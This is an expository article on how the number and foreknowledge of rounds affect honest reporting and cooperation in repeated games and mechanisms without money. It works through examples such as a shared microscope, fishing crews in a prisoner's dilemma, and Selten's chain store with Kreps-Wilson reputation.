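# Truth-Telling in Repeated Games and Mechanisms: How the Number of Rounds Changes What Is Optimal

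## Truthful reports, repeated rounds and kinds of ending

Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that studies mechanisms, which are rules for turning people's reports into a joint decision. For example, a school district asks families to rank schools, an auctioneer asks for bids, and a hospital asks its departments how badly each needs the operating room on Friday. The people reporting know something that the person running the mechanism does not, and they have a stake in the result, so the mechanism has to give them a reason to be honest. The theory of repeated games studies what happens when the same people play the same game many times and can respond to what happened before. Both subjects apply when people have a reason to be honest only because there will be future rounds. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how many rounds remain and on who knows that number.

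### One good, two claimants, no money

Suppose a laboratory has one microscope and two research teams want it today. The microscope is worth either 2 or 10 to each team, with equal chances and independently of the other team, and only the team itself knows which. If the director could see the true values, she would give the microscope to a team that values it at 10 whenever there is one. At least one team values it at 10 three times in four, so the average value would be ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 2 = 8. Economists call this outcome the first-best.

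The director cannot see the values, so she asks each team for its value, gives the microscope to the higher claim and tosses a coin if the claims are equal. A team with a true value of 2 loses nothing by claiming 10 and improves its chances. Both teams therefore always claim 10, the coin always decides, and the average falls from 8 to 6, a welfare gap of 2. A cleverer rule does not help much. If a claim of 10 has a better chance than a claim of 2, both teams will still always claim 10, and if the chances are equal, the director gains nothing by asking. Blanchard and Jaillet (2024) make the general point in *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* that in a single round without payments, reports can show at most whether a claimant wants the good at all, not how much.

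Payments would solve this problem, and much of mechanism design relies on them. But a food bank does not want to charge the pantries it supplies. Charging is also unwanted for school places, anti-poverty programs and often computing time inside an organization.

A second round gives the director a substitute for payments. She can announce that a team that claims 10 today will have a worse chance of getting the microscope next month. A team with little use for the microscope today then has a reason to say so and save its priority for a day when it needs it. Balseiro, Gurkan and Sun (2019), in *Multiagent Mechanism Design Without Money*, build a mechanism on this idea for a game that never ends. Promises of favorable future allocations and threats of unfavorable ones lead people to report their values truthfully in every period.

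The expected payoff from all later rounds is the continuation value, and the arithmetic of honesty is a comparison between it and today's gain. Say a lie brings an extra g today and lowers the liar's continuation value by L. If the liar gives next round's payoffs a weight of δ relative to today's, with δ between 0 and 1, honesty is worthwhile when

g ≤ δ × L.

In a final round that everybody recognizes as final, L is zero and the director is back with her coin.

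### What counts as an equilibrium, and what counts as truthful

The single day with the microscope is the stage game, the game that the players repeat. A strategy for the repeated game specifies what a player will do in every round after every possible history, including histories the player does not expect.

Game theorists call a strategy dominant if it is best whatever the other players do. The standard example is bidding in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the object is worth 60 to a bidder. Bidding 70 instead of 60 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 60 and 70, in which case the bidder wins but pays more than the object is worth to them. Bidding 50 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 50 and 60, in which case the bidder loses an object they could have bought for less than it is worth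 to them. So bidding 60 is never worse than any other bid, and the bidder doesn't need to guess what the rivals will bid.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. This is a weaker requirement than dominance. Everyone driving on the right is a Nash equilibrium, but driving on the right is not a dominant strategy, because driving on the left is better where everyone else does so, as in Britain.

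In games with several rounds, Nash equilibrium lets in threats that nobody would carry out. Imagine the director of a food bank who tells two pantries that if either exaggerates its need this week, she will throw away next week's delivery. If the pantries believe her, both report honestly, she never has to act, and nobody gains by changing strategy. This is a Nash equilibrium. Yet if a pantry did exaggerate, a director who wants the food to reach people would deliver it anyway. Subgame-perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten defined in 1975, excludes such cases by requiring the strategies to be best responses from every point that the game could reach, so that a threat must be worth carrying out when the time comes. (A director who can bind herself in advance escapes the problem, and mechanism design usually grants her that power. The people who report do not have it.)

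The same test applies to promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives an early example from David Hume, in which one farmer's corn is ripe today and the neighbor's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by helping each other, but the farmer who receives help today has no reason to return it tomorrow. The neighbor can foresee this and doesn't help, so both harvests suffer. If the two moved simultaneously, this would be the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players can cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

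When players hold private information, as the two teams do, the usual standard is perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It extends the requirement of credible threats to players who act on beliefs about what the others know and update those beliefs by the rules of probability as play goes on.

A mechanism is incentive compatible if nobody gains by misreporting, but this definition is incomplete without an equilibrium concept. Requiring truth-telling to be a dominant strategy, so that it is optimal whatever others report, is much stronger than requiring it to be optimal when everyone else is truthful.

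When there are many rounds, "truthful" in the strict sense means reporting one's actual value in every round, whatever has happened before. Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014) call this strong truthtelling. Under this strategy, even a player who has lied returns to the truth. They define the strategy after lies partly so that they can check lies one at a time. If no single lie followed by a return to honesty makes the player better off, no finite string of lies does either.

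Being truthful on average is weaker than being truthful in every report. Suppose the director allows each team to claim 10 on half of all days, which is how often an honest team would claim it. A team could make all of those claims on the wrong days, and its record would still look perfect even though its individual reports were worthless.

Under approximate truthfulness, people could gain a little by lying, but the analyst assumes that they do not bother. Blanchard and Jaillet compare their results, which leave no gain from lying, with earlier work on artificial currency, which leaves a small one. When values come in a few discrete levels, the approximate mechanism gets closer to the first-best than an exact one generally can. Two correct theorems about "truthful" allocation may therefore give different achievable welfare gaps.

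### How a game can end

The horizon of a repeated game is the number of rounds and what the players know about that number. *Payoff Control in Repeated Games* (2021) covers most cases by giving each round a continuation probability, which is the chance that another round follows. The chance of reaching round t is the product of the continuation probabilities of all earlier rounds.

| Ending | Chance of another round | Example |
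|---|---|---|
| Known last round | 1 until the last round, then 0 | A contract for twelve monthly deliveries |
| Random end, constant chance | The same p after every round | Two traders who may lose touch in any week |
| Random end, known latest date | Between 0 and 1, then 0 at the latest date | A one-year lease that either side may cancel |
| Fixed end, not common knowledge | 1, then 0, but the players have different information about when | A colleague who has quietly accepted another job |
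| No end | 1 after every round | An idealization |

When players know which round is last, they can reason backward from it, and in the prisoner's dilemma this reasoning rules out cooperation in every round. With a constant chance p of continuing after each round, there is no known last round to reason backward from. If p is 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, but a player who has reached round 50 can expect just as many further rounds as a player in round 1.

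In theory, a random end with a known latest date behaves more like a known last round than like a constant chance of ending. Gregory Kavka in 1983, and later John Carroll, observed that backward reasoning needs only an upper bound that is common knowledge, meaning that all know it, all know that all know it, and so on. If the players ever reached the bound they would defect there, so they would also defect one round earlier, and so on back to the first round. Such bounds seem easy to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopkeeper who cannot make more than one sale a second or live for a thousand years, and so will make fewer than 10¹² sales to any one customer. A constant p rules out such a bound only on the odd assumption that the two might still be trading after a thousand years.

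Backward reasoning can rule out cooperation even when the number of rounds has no upper bound. Neal Becker and Ann Cudd pointed out that if the chance of continuing becomes small enough and stays small, players can compute a date after which the future no longer outweighs an immediate gain, and reason backward from there. An example in Benoît and Krishna's *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (1998) shows how sensitive this can be to the payoffs. In their prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation pays each player 2, joint defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets x while the other player loses 3. The continuation probability starts near 1 and falls toward ½ without ever reaching it, so late in the game permanent cooperation is worth slightly more than 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4. With the same continuation probabilities, cooperation survives if x is 4 but disappears from the whole game if x is 5, because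 defecting is then better late in the game.

Benoît and Krishna conclude that an infinite duration is neither necessary nor sufficient for repetition to matter. The example shows that it is not sufficient. It is not necessary because some stage games have several equilibria, so players can use a good one as a reward and a bad one as a punishment even at the end of a finite game.

When the end is fixed but not common knowledge, a single list of continuation probabilities cannot describe the game, because the players would assign different probabilities. Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke (2012) studied such a game in *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end*. One player receives the true number of rounds, the other receives that number minus five, and neither learns which message is true. A player who reads "15" knows that the game lasts 15 or 20 rounds. If it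 lasts 20, the partner has read "20" and must allow for 25 rounds, and so must also consider that the other player has read "25" and allows for 30. Both players know that the game is finite, and each knows that the other knows it, but there is no round that both can treat as the agreed end. Joint defection throughout and cooperation until the second-last round are both subgame-perfect outcomes of this game.

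Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in repeated games when the number of stages is not commonly known*, finds that an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, studies two partners who each privately know when they will leave, with the partnership ending at the first departure. The game would have a known last round if the dates were public, and a constant chance of ending if neither partner knew even her own date. When the dates are private and unrelated, cooperation lasts until the final period and requires exactly as much patience as if neither partner knew either date. A partner with two periods left still cooperates because she expects the other to be planning for a longer future. When the dates are very likely to coincide, simple threats of retaliation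 fail, but Salmi constructs an equilibrium with some randomizing near the end that comes close to full cooperation in long games.

News about when the game will end can also arrive during play, as when a rumor spreads that the plant will close. *Repeated games with public uncertain duration process* (Neyman and Sorin, 2009) studies the case in which all players receive the same news. Experimenters can also tell players nothing about the ending, a case that theory has trouble classifying. *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma* (Normann and Wallace) tests an unknown ending alongside a known one and two random ones.

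### Why a chance of stopping works like impatience

The weight δ that a player gives to next round's payoff is the discount factor. Games without end need one for a dull reason: a payoff of 1 in every round adds up to infinity, and so does a payoff of 2, so plain sums cannot rank them. (Some theorists use the long-run average per round instead.)

A continuation probability p enters the sums in exactly the same way. A player collects the payoff of round t, written u with the subscript t, only if the game gets that far, which has probability p multiplied by itself t − 1 times. The expected total is therefore

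u₁ + p·u₂ + p²·u₃ + …,

and this is the total for an endless game with discount factor p. Where both forces are present they combine. If the game stops after each round with probability q and the interest rate per round is r, *Evolutionary games on graphs* has the formula δ = (1 − q)/(1 + r). A 5% risk of stopping and 2% interest give a discount factor of about 0.93.

The equivalence holds for expected payoffs but not for the payoffs players actually receive, as Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*. With a payoff of 1 per round and p = 0.9, the discounted game is worth exactly 10. The game with a random end is worth 10 on average, but it has a one in ten chance of stopping after the first round and paying only 1. For players who care only about expected totals, the two games have the same equilibria.

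A model needs separate numbers for the continuation probability and for impatience when players do not know how many rounds have already passed. In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022), one long-lived player meets a succession of short-lived players who are unsure of the date. The continuation probability affects their beliefs about how long the game has been running, but the long-lived player's impatience does not.

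### Repetition can also work against honesty

Extra rounds have helped so far, but they can also do harm. In a single second-price auction, bidding honestly is a dominant strategy, but bidders who meet every week can agree to take turns winning at a low price. A shopper who sees a price only once should buy if the object is worth more to them than the price. If the same seller will set next month's price after seeing this month's decision, the shopper has a reason to turn down a good offer in order to seem to value the object less.

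Collecting reports one after another can give people a reason to lie, even under an allocation rule that makes truth a dominant strategy when everyone reports at once. Schummer and Velez (2019) show that in some equilibria a person strictly prefers to lie, because a truthful report would lead those who report later to false conclusions about other people's preferences. They also find conditions that rule this out, but the conditions concern the particular rule and what people know about each other. So whether repetition favors honesty has to be worked out separately for each mechanism.

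## The prisoner's dilemma played a fixed number of times

Two fishing crews work the same coast. Every evening they simultaneously give each other a tip about where the fish are, and the next day each finds out whether the tip it received was true. An honest tip helps the crew that receives it and hurts the crew that gives it, because good spots get crowded. The table shows what each crew earns, with the row crew's earnings listed first.

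| | Other crew is honest | Other crew lies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Lies | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

On a single evening, a crew gets a higher payoff by lying, whatever the other crew does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other crew is honest, and 1 instead of 0 if the other crew lies. So this is a prisoner's dilemma, with honesty as cooperation and lying as defection.

### Three evenings, solved from the last

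Suppose the season has three evenings left and both crews know it. Neither crew can reward or punish the other after the third evening, so on that evening they play as if the game were played only once, and both lie.

On the second evening, the crews can foresee that each will earn 1 on the third, whatever they say tonight. The possible totals are therefore 6, 4, 2 and 1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Adding 1 to every number doesn't change which choice is better, so both lie again. On the first evening, each crew expects 2 from the evenings to come, which makes the totals 7, 5, 3 and 2, and lying is still better. Each crew earns 3 over the three evenings, instead of the 9 it would have earned if both had been honest.

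The same steps work for thirty evenings or three thousand. The method is called backward induction, and the collapse of honesty from the last round back to the first is called unraveling. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa set out the argument in their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957), but they did not expect sensible people to behave this way. By 1960, the view that reasonable people will cooperate if they play repeatedly was known as the "Luce and Raiffa conjecture". *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Lave, 1960) defends it against early experiments that had found little cooperation.

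### Conditions for unraveling

Backward induction can start only if both crews know which evening is the last. It also needs a stage game with a single equilibrium, because otherwise behavior on the last evening could depend on what happened earlier. And it must be common knowledge that both crews are rational.

Common knowledge of rationality is a demanding assumption. On the last evening, a crew lies because lying has the higher payoff. On the evening before, it also has to believe that the other crew is rational and will therefore lie on the last evening whatever happens before then. One evening earlier, it has to believe that the other crew believes the same about it. Each additional round requires another layer of belief, so a game of 100 rounds requires 99 layers. If the crews' beliefs stop at nine layers, the argument shows that they will lie in the last ten rounds but doesn't determine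 what they will do in the first 90.

The crews must also keep these beliefs despite evidence against them. Suppose they have somehow exchanged honest tips on the first 97 of 100 evenings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument requires each crew to be sure the other will lie on the 98th, although neither has ever seen the other lie. Some philosophers have concluded that the assumptions are self-defeating. A crew that defied the prediction by being honest early on might convince its partner that it does not reason in the textbook way, and both crews would then do better than the textbook argument predicts.

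In one version of the centipede, a related game, two players take turns at a stack of one-dollar bills. Each takes one bill or two, and the game ends as soon as somebody takes two. Backward induction has the first player take two bills on the first move. The usual objection is that this conclusion depends on what rational players would do at points they never reach. *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann 1998) proves the same conclusion assuming only that, at the start, it is common knowledge that the players will choose rationally at the points they actually reach. If play could get past the first move under this assumption, there would be a last point it could reach. The player who moved just before that point would have known that the opponent was about to end the game, and would have earned more by ending it first. Play therefore could not have reached that point, so the game must end on the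 first move. Aumann notes that in other games of this type the same assumption does not generally lead to the backward-induction outcome. The crews' game is also of a different type, because the crews choose simultaneously.

In the prisoner's dilemma, another way to avoid the doubtful points is to require only a Nash equilibrium. Nash equilibrium allows empty threats like the food bank director's, but even these can't keep the crews honest. Suppose some Nash equilibrium involves honest tips, and consider the last evening on which either crew might be honest. A crew that planned to be honest that evening could lie instead and gain immediately. If it then kept lying, it would earn at least 1 an evening whatever the other crew did. That is no less than it would have earned anyway, since both crews planned to lie on all the later evenings and earn 1 each. The partner therefore can't punish the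 lie, so the crew gains by lying and the original plan was not a Nash equilibrium.

The general reason, given in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games* (Milchtaich and Weiss, 2002), is that the others cannot punish a player whose equilibrium payoff in the single game is already the lowest they can force on that player. No finite number of repetitions changes this. An early version of Abraham Neyman's work on game length, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, notes that both players defect at every stage even in correlated equilibria, where players may act on signals from a shared randomizing device.

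Lying is dominant in the single game but, as *Reputation and Repeated Games* notes, lying every evening is not dominant in the repeated one. Suppose the other crew will be honest until somebody lies to it and lie from then on. Over three evenings, constant lying earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, while two honest evenings followed by a lie earn 3 + 3 + 5 = 11. Constant lying is the right choice against a partner whose behavior doesn't depend on how the crew treats it, but it can be a mistake against one who rewards honesty. A crew that doubts its partner's reasoning can therefore have a good reason to be honest for a while.

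### No last round

The crews now fish this coast indefinitely, with a discount factor of δ. Both play a grim trigger strategy, meaning each is honest until betrayed and then lies forever.

A crew that lies tonight earns 5 instead of 3, so g, the immediate gain, is 2. From tomorrow on it earns 1 an evening instead of 3. A loss of 2 on every future evening has a value, counted from tomorrow, of

L = 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

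Honesty is worthwhile when g ≤ δ × L. Here that means 2 ≤ 2δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ ½. The threat is also credible, because once both crews expect lies forever, neither gains by being honest alone.

A chance of continuing works like a discount factor, so crews that don't discount at all can be honest if each evening has at least an even chance of being followed by another. At exactly even odds, the season lasts two evenings on average, and the crews can still be honest because they can't tell which evening is the last. If they know the number of evenings in advance, even a season of three thousand is not long enough to sustain honesty.

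A harsher punishment could not lower the threshold for constant honesty, because a crew can always secure 1 by lying. But the crews could get by with less patience if they took turns, with one lying and the other honest on odd evenings and the roles reversed on even ones. The crew due to be honest earns nothing tonight, 5 tomorrow, nothing the evening after, and so on. If it lies instead, it earns 1 tonight and every evening after. Taking turns is at least as good if 5δ/(1 − δ²) ≥ 1/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ ¼. Crews with a discount factor between ¼ and ½ can therefore take turns exploiting each other, for an undiscounted average of 2.5 each, but they cannot sustain honesty every evening, which would earn them 3 each.

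Results about which outcomes repetition can sustain are called folk theorems, because game theorists knew the original one well before anybody published it. James Friedman published an important version in 1971. It shows that if the players are patient enough, a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the endless game can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than some equilibrium of the single game does. The players again use the grim trigger, following the plan until somebody departs from it and then playing that single-game equilibrium forever.

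Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extend Friedman's result to outcomes that his threat is too mild to support. They replace the equilibrium payoff with a benchmark that can be lower, the minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the other players can force on a player who responds as well as possible. Both benchmarks are 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, but they differ when, for example, two firms choose how much to produce. In ordinary competition both firms make a profit, but either could produce so much that its rival makes none. The threat of doing so can therefore sustain outcomes that are worse for one firm than ordinary competition.

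Flooding also hurts the firm that does it, so somebody has to punish a firm that refuses to punish, then somebody has to punish anyone who refuses to do that, and so on. With discounting, these punishments may have to grow more and more severe, and there is a limit to how severe they can be. In Fudenberg and Maskin's strategy for two players, both punish each other for a set number of periods after any deviation and then return to the plan. Cheating during the punishment restarts it. With three or more players, this kind of mutual punishment may be impossible, so Fudenberg and Maskin reward players afterwards for carrying out a punishment. The game must allow the punishers to be rewarded without also rewarding the player they punished, and Fudenberg and Maskin impose a technical condition that guarantees this.

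The theorems cover bad outcomes as well as good ones. Two very patient crews can be honest every evening, or they can lie every evening, which is an equilibrium at any level of patience. One crew could also be honest every evening while the other lies every second time. The exploited crew would average 1.5 and the other 4, and the exploited crew would accept this because it would get only 1 if the arrangement broke down. Neither theorem makes any of these outcomes more likely than another. A designer who proves that honesty is an equilibrium of a repeated mechanism still needs a reason to expect the participants to settle on it.

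### A known end with something left to lose

Unraveling starts in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma because the only equilibrium there is for both players to defect. The next example is a game whose last round has two equilibria.

| | Cooperate | Settle | Fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Settle | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Fight | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player earns 3 if both settle and 1 if both fight, and in either case neither gains by changing alone. If both cooperate, each earns 4, but this is not an equilibrium of the single game because a player who settles against a cooperator earns 5.

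Suppose the players meet exactly twice and know it. They plan to cooperate in round 1 and settle in round 2, but to fight in round 2 if anyone deviates in round 1. Following the plan earns 4 + 3 = 7, while deviating in round 1 to get 5 earns 5 + 1 = 6. So both cooperate in round 1, even though they know round 2 is the last. The threat is credible, in the sense of subgame perfection, because a player who expects a fight does best to fight. If the players discount, the gain of 1 in round 1 must be at most δ times the loss of 2 in round 2, so they again need a discount factor of at least ½.

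Without the option to fight, this game is a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs 5, 4, 3 and 0, and cooperation unravels. Adding that option lets the players hurt each other, which makes cooperation possible even though they never fight. Designers usually prefer a mechanism with only one equilibrium because they can predict what it will do. But in a game with a known end, having only one equilibrium can leave no way to reward or punish anybody.

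Benoît and Krishna (1985) prove the general theorem in *Finitely Repeated Games*. Under weak conditions, a game repeated enough times has subgame-perfect equilibria whose average payoffs come as close as one likes to any feasible outcome that gives each player more than their minimax payoff. The main condition is that each player has two different equilibrium payoffs when the game is played once. Milchtaich and Weiss add that with more than two players, the set of feasible payoffs must also be rich enough.

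The game has to be long enough for the threatened punishment to deter cheating. If settling against a cooperator paid 10 instead of 5, the gain from cheating would be 6, and a single closing round with 2 at stake would not be enough to deter it. Three closing rounds would be enough, because each player would get 6 less by fighting in all three than by settling in all three. The players would cooperate until the last three rounds, which hardly affect the average payoff in a game of 300 rounds.

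When the players disagree about which equilibrium is better, they can play several in turn during the closing phase. In Benoît and Krishna's later synthesis, the players go through each person's best and worst equilibrium in sequence. If somebody cheats, they play that person's worst equilibrium throughout instead. Lones Smith showed in 1995 that it is enough for one player to have two equilibrium payoffs at the outset, provided the others can use the threat of the lower one to make that player act in ways that vary a second player's payoff, and so on until every player can be threatened.

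Benoît and Krishna conclude from this that any repeated game, finite or infinite, consists of a long main part followed by an end-game, and that what matters is whether the end-game contains a large enough threat. This view seems to explain more than the contrast between finite and infinite games does. The two kinds of game are still not interchangeable, because for a fixed discount factor, a very long finite game may sustain different outcomes from the infinite game.

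In the two-round example, the threat to fight a cheater may not be carried out. Once a player has cheated, both players would rather settle than fight, including the one who was cheated. If they can talk before round 2, they may well agree to settle, and a player who expects this will cheat in round 1. Subgame perfection does not rule out the threat, because it considers only what one player could gain by changing strategy alone.

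A known last round can also stop being a dilemma by the time the players reach it. Milchtaich and Weiss study people who come to care about each other the longer they cooperate. Suppose that each crew at first cares only about its own catch, and that each honest evening multiplies the weight on its own payoff by 0.8, with the rest of the weight going to the two crews' average. A lie on evening t gives the liar 5 and the pair an average of 2.5, so the liar values it at 2.5 + 2.5 × 0.8ᵗ⁻¹. By the ninth evening this is below 3, the value of honesty, so in a season of nine or more evenings the crews can be honest throughout, including on the last. In a season of eight, lying to an honest partner on the last evening is still slightly better than honesty, so the crews cannot both be honest every evening. A longer season therefore helps here even though everyone knows when it ends, but this result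 assumes that affection grows this way and disappears after a single lie.

### An end that is uncertain

Suppose a storm could end the season on any evening, but if none does, the harbor closes on October 31. Kavka and Carroll considered this kind of case, where the end is random but the latest possible date is commonly known. Honesty unravels backward from October 31, as it would from a fixed end. Even a 99% chance of another evening doesn't help, because the crews already know what they will do on that evening. Carroll's *Indefinite terminating points and the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (1987) used this result to question how much we can learn about real dealings, which are all finite, from cooperation in infinitely repeated games.

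Whether cooperation survives also depends on the stage game. Benoît and Krishna discuss work from 1995 by Douglas Bernheim and Aniruddha Dasgupta, in which the chance of another round falls toward zero without ever reaching it. With a finite list of choices and a single equilibrium, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the game unravels by Becker and Cudd's argument. If the players instead choose a level of effort on a continuous scale, some cooperation can survive, because they can cooperate just slightly more than in the single-game equilibrium. When payoffs are smooth, a small extra effort of size x benefits the partner roughly in proportion to x, but the player's gain from withdrawing it is roughly proportional to x², which is far smaller. Even a small chance of another round can outweigh that gain. The chance of continuing must not fall too fast, but a chance of 1/t after round t is well within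 the limit.

Larry Samuelson showed in 1987 that cooperation can occur in equilibrium if players have private information about the number of rounds. Earlier explanations of this kind had assumed that the players did not know the number at all, which Samuelson considered uncomfortably strong in many cases.

Salmi's model of partners with private departure dates shows why the unraveling stops and how much privacy that takes. Suppose the payoffs are changed so that an honest tip always lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3. Each crew knows when it will leave the coast, but not when the other will. A crew that will leave after tomorrow's exchange will lie tomorrow, since it has nothing to lose. Honesty tonight lowers its payoff by 1 but keeps the partner honest tomorrow, which is worth 3, unless the partner is leaving at the same time and will lie anyway. So the crew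 is honest tonight if there is at least a one in three chance that the partner will stay longer.

Now suppose the departure dates may coincide for a common reason, such as a new fishing ban. In Salmi's model with these payoffs, simple trigger strategies can work if the probability of a common date is below one half. Above one half, they fail, and the crews need Salmi's equilibrium with randomization.

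Neyman's *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999) asks how small the uncertainty can be. Call the number of rounds T. The players' information meets three conditions:

- The players always know T to within K rounds, for some fixed K.
- With probability 1 − ε, they know T exactly, and this knowledge is mutual to order εT. Mutual knowledge of order 1 means that both know T, order 2 that both also know that both know it, and so on.
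- T is random, but its deviation from its average is exponentially small.

In a game of about 1,000 rounds with an ε of 0.01, both players know the exact length in 99 cases out of 100, and there are ten layers of knowing that the other knows. Unraveling uses up about one layer per round, so ten layers unravel only roughly the last ten rounds, and reaching the start would take about a thousand. In earlier rounds, a player cannot rule out that the partner thinks that the player thinks, and so on, that the game will last longer. Under these conditions, Neyman finds that subgame-perfect equilibria can approximate any feasible outcome above the minimax payoffs, and not only in the prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier version of the paper, the players knew T to within a single round, but the result was for Nash equilibrium.

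As Milchtaich and Weiss point out, the construction requires some chance, however tiny, that the game goes on for an arbitrarily long time. Otherwise there would be a commonly known latest date, and the crews would be in the same position as with October 31. The messages of 15, 20, 25 and 30 rounds in *Finitely repeated prisoners’ dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* likewise form a chain with no upper limit. Real situations may not have such an open end, and one can fairly object that every human relationship has some upper bound on its length. It is less clear that two people ever have common knowledge of that bound and reason back from it for thousands of steps.

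Lying every evening remains an equilibrium in all these cases. Under the conditions of Neyman's theorem, the proof that honesty is impossible no longer applies, but the theorem is not a reason for the crews to choose honesty.

### Players who nearly optimize, or who cannot count

The remaining explanations for cooperation keep the known last round but change the assumptions about the players. One is that players have small doubts about whether their partner is fully rational. Another, which Roy Radner proposed in 1980 while studying collusion among firms with long but finite lives, is that players might not bother to pursue very small gains. In a near-equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, no player can raise their average payoff per round by more than a small amount ε.

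Suppose the crews follow "be honest until betrayed" for 100 evenings, with the original payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each earns 300. If one crew changes its strategy, it does best by lying only on the last evening, which earns it 302. The gain is 0.02 per evening, so honesty throughout is a near-equilibrium for players who ignore gains of that size. The gain per evening shrinks as the game gets longer.

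Benoît and Krishna report the objection that a small average gain can hide a large total. Over 10,000 rounds, a tolerance of 0.02 a round would let a player give up 200. In 1988 the economists Chou and Geanakoplos therefore limited the total sacrifice instead, which in the crews' case is 2 however long the season lasts. But the whole sacrifice falls on the last evening, when a crew that could earn 5 settles for 3, and a crew deciding that evening would not consider the loss negligible. The near-equilibrium is plausible for people who choose a policy at the start of the season and keep to it, but much less plausible for people who reconsider every night.

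Limited memory works differently, because the players want to exploit the last round but can't. Neyman's (1985) *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* restricts players to strategies that a small enough finite automaton can carry out. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of internal states. Each state determines an action, and the current state and the other player's action together determine the next state. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* measures a strategy's complexity by the number of states in the smallest automaton that can play it.

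"Be honest until betrayed" takes two states, one for before a betrayal and one for after. A machine that exploits it by lying only on the 100th evening needs 100 states. It receives an honest tip every evening, so it can identify the 100th only by counting, and if it returned to an earlier state, it would repeat itself from there and never reach the lie. A machine with 99 states could lie on the 99th evening, but it would then earn 5 + 1 over the last two evenings instead of 3 + 3, which is no improvement. Lying even earlier is worse. So if each crew's limit is between 2 and 99 states, honesty on all 100 evenings is an exact equilibrium, meaning that no crew can gain anything by switching to another machine within its limit.

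The limit on states can be much higher than the number of rounds, so the result does not depend on a limit like 99 states for 100 rounds, which may seem artificial because most people can count to 100. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends the result to long games in which both machines have at least as many states as there are rounds, as long as the limit on one of them grows more slowly than exponentially with the length of the game. That machine could count the rounds if it used its states for nothing else. But if its partner expects a long and intricate pattern of moves and punishes any mistake, the machine has to use its states to store the pattern, and too few remain to count the rounds.

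## Reputation before a known end: the chain store and the adviser

Limited memory can keep the crews honest by making the last evening hard to single out. A small doubt about the partner can have the same effect, even on players who count perfectly and know when the game ends. Game theorists first showed this for threats, in a story about a chain of shops, and then applied the idea to advice.

### Twenty towns

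In 1978, Reinhard Selten described a chain store with a branch in each of 20 towns. Each town has one business owner who could open a rival shop. The owners decide one after another, and each knows what happened in the earlier towns. The table gives the payoffs from Trockel's *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (1986).

| What happens | Store earns | Owner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Owner stays out | 5 | 1 |
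| Owner enters, store shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| Owner enters, store starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

The obvious plan for the store is to fight the first few owners who enter, to deter the rest. Trockel calculates that if it fights seven times and the next nine owners stay out, it earns 45 from those nine towns alone, more than the 40 it would earn by sharing all 20 markets.

Backward induction rules this plan out. In the 20th town there are no later owners to deter, so the store will share and the owner will enter, whatever has happened before. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier town, as it did to honesty in the crews' game, so all 20 owners enter and the store never fights. Unlike the crews' game, this one also has a Nash equilibrium with a different outcome, in which the store would fight any owner who entered, so none does. That equilibrium is not subgame perfect, because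 the store's threat to fight is not credible.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that even if the chain store had fought in every earlier town, the next owner would not change their mind. The crews faced the same difficulty after 97 honest evenings. Selten accepted the logic but expected well-informed people to ignore it, and he called the result the chain store paradox.

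### A one-in-a-thousand doubt

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) changes one assumption. The owners think there is a small chance that the store gains from price wars, perhaps because its costs are unusual or its manager likes fighting. A store of this type is called tough, and it always fights. An ordinary store has the payoffs in the table, and only the store knows which type it is. The store's reputation is the probability that the owners assign to its being tough.

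An owner who enters gets 2 if the store shares and 0 if it fights, while staying out guarantees 1, so entering is better only if the chance of a fight is below ½. In the last town an ordinary store will share, so the chance of a fight there equals the store's reputation, and the owner stays out if that is above ½.

Now suppose two towns are left and the reputation is 30%. An ordinary store has to randomize between fighting and sharing. If it were certain to fight, the last owner would learn nothing from a fight, the reputation would stay at 30%, and the last owner would enter, so the store would have given up 2 for no benefit. If it were certain to share, a fight would prove the store tough and keep the last owner out, so an ordinary store could give up 2 today to gain 3 tomorrow. It therefore fights just often enough that a fight raises its reputation to exactly 50%. At 50% the last owner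 is indifferent between entering and staying out, and stays out two times in three. The store's expected gain from fighting is then 2, the same as what it gives up, so it is willing to randomize.

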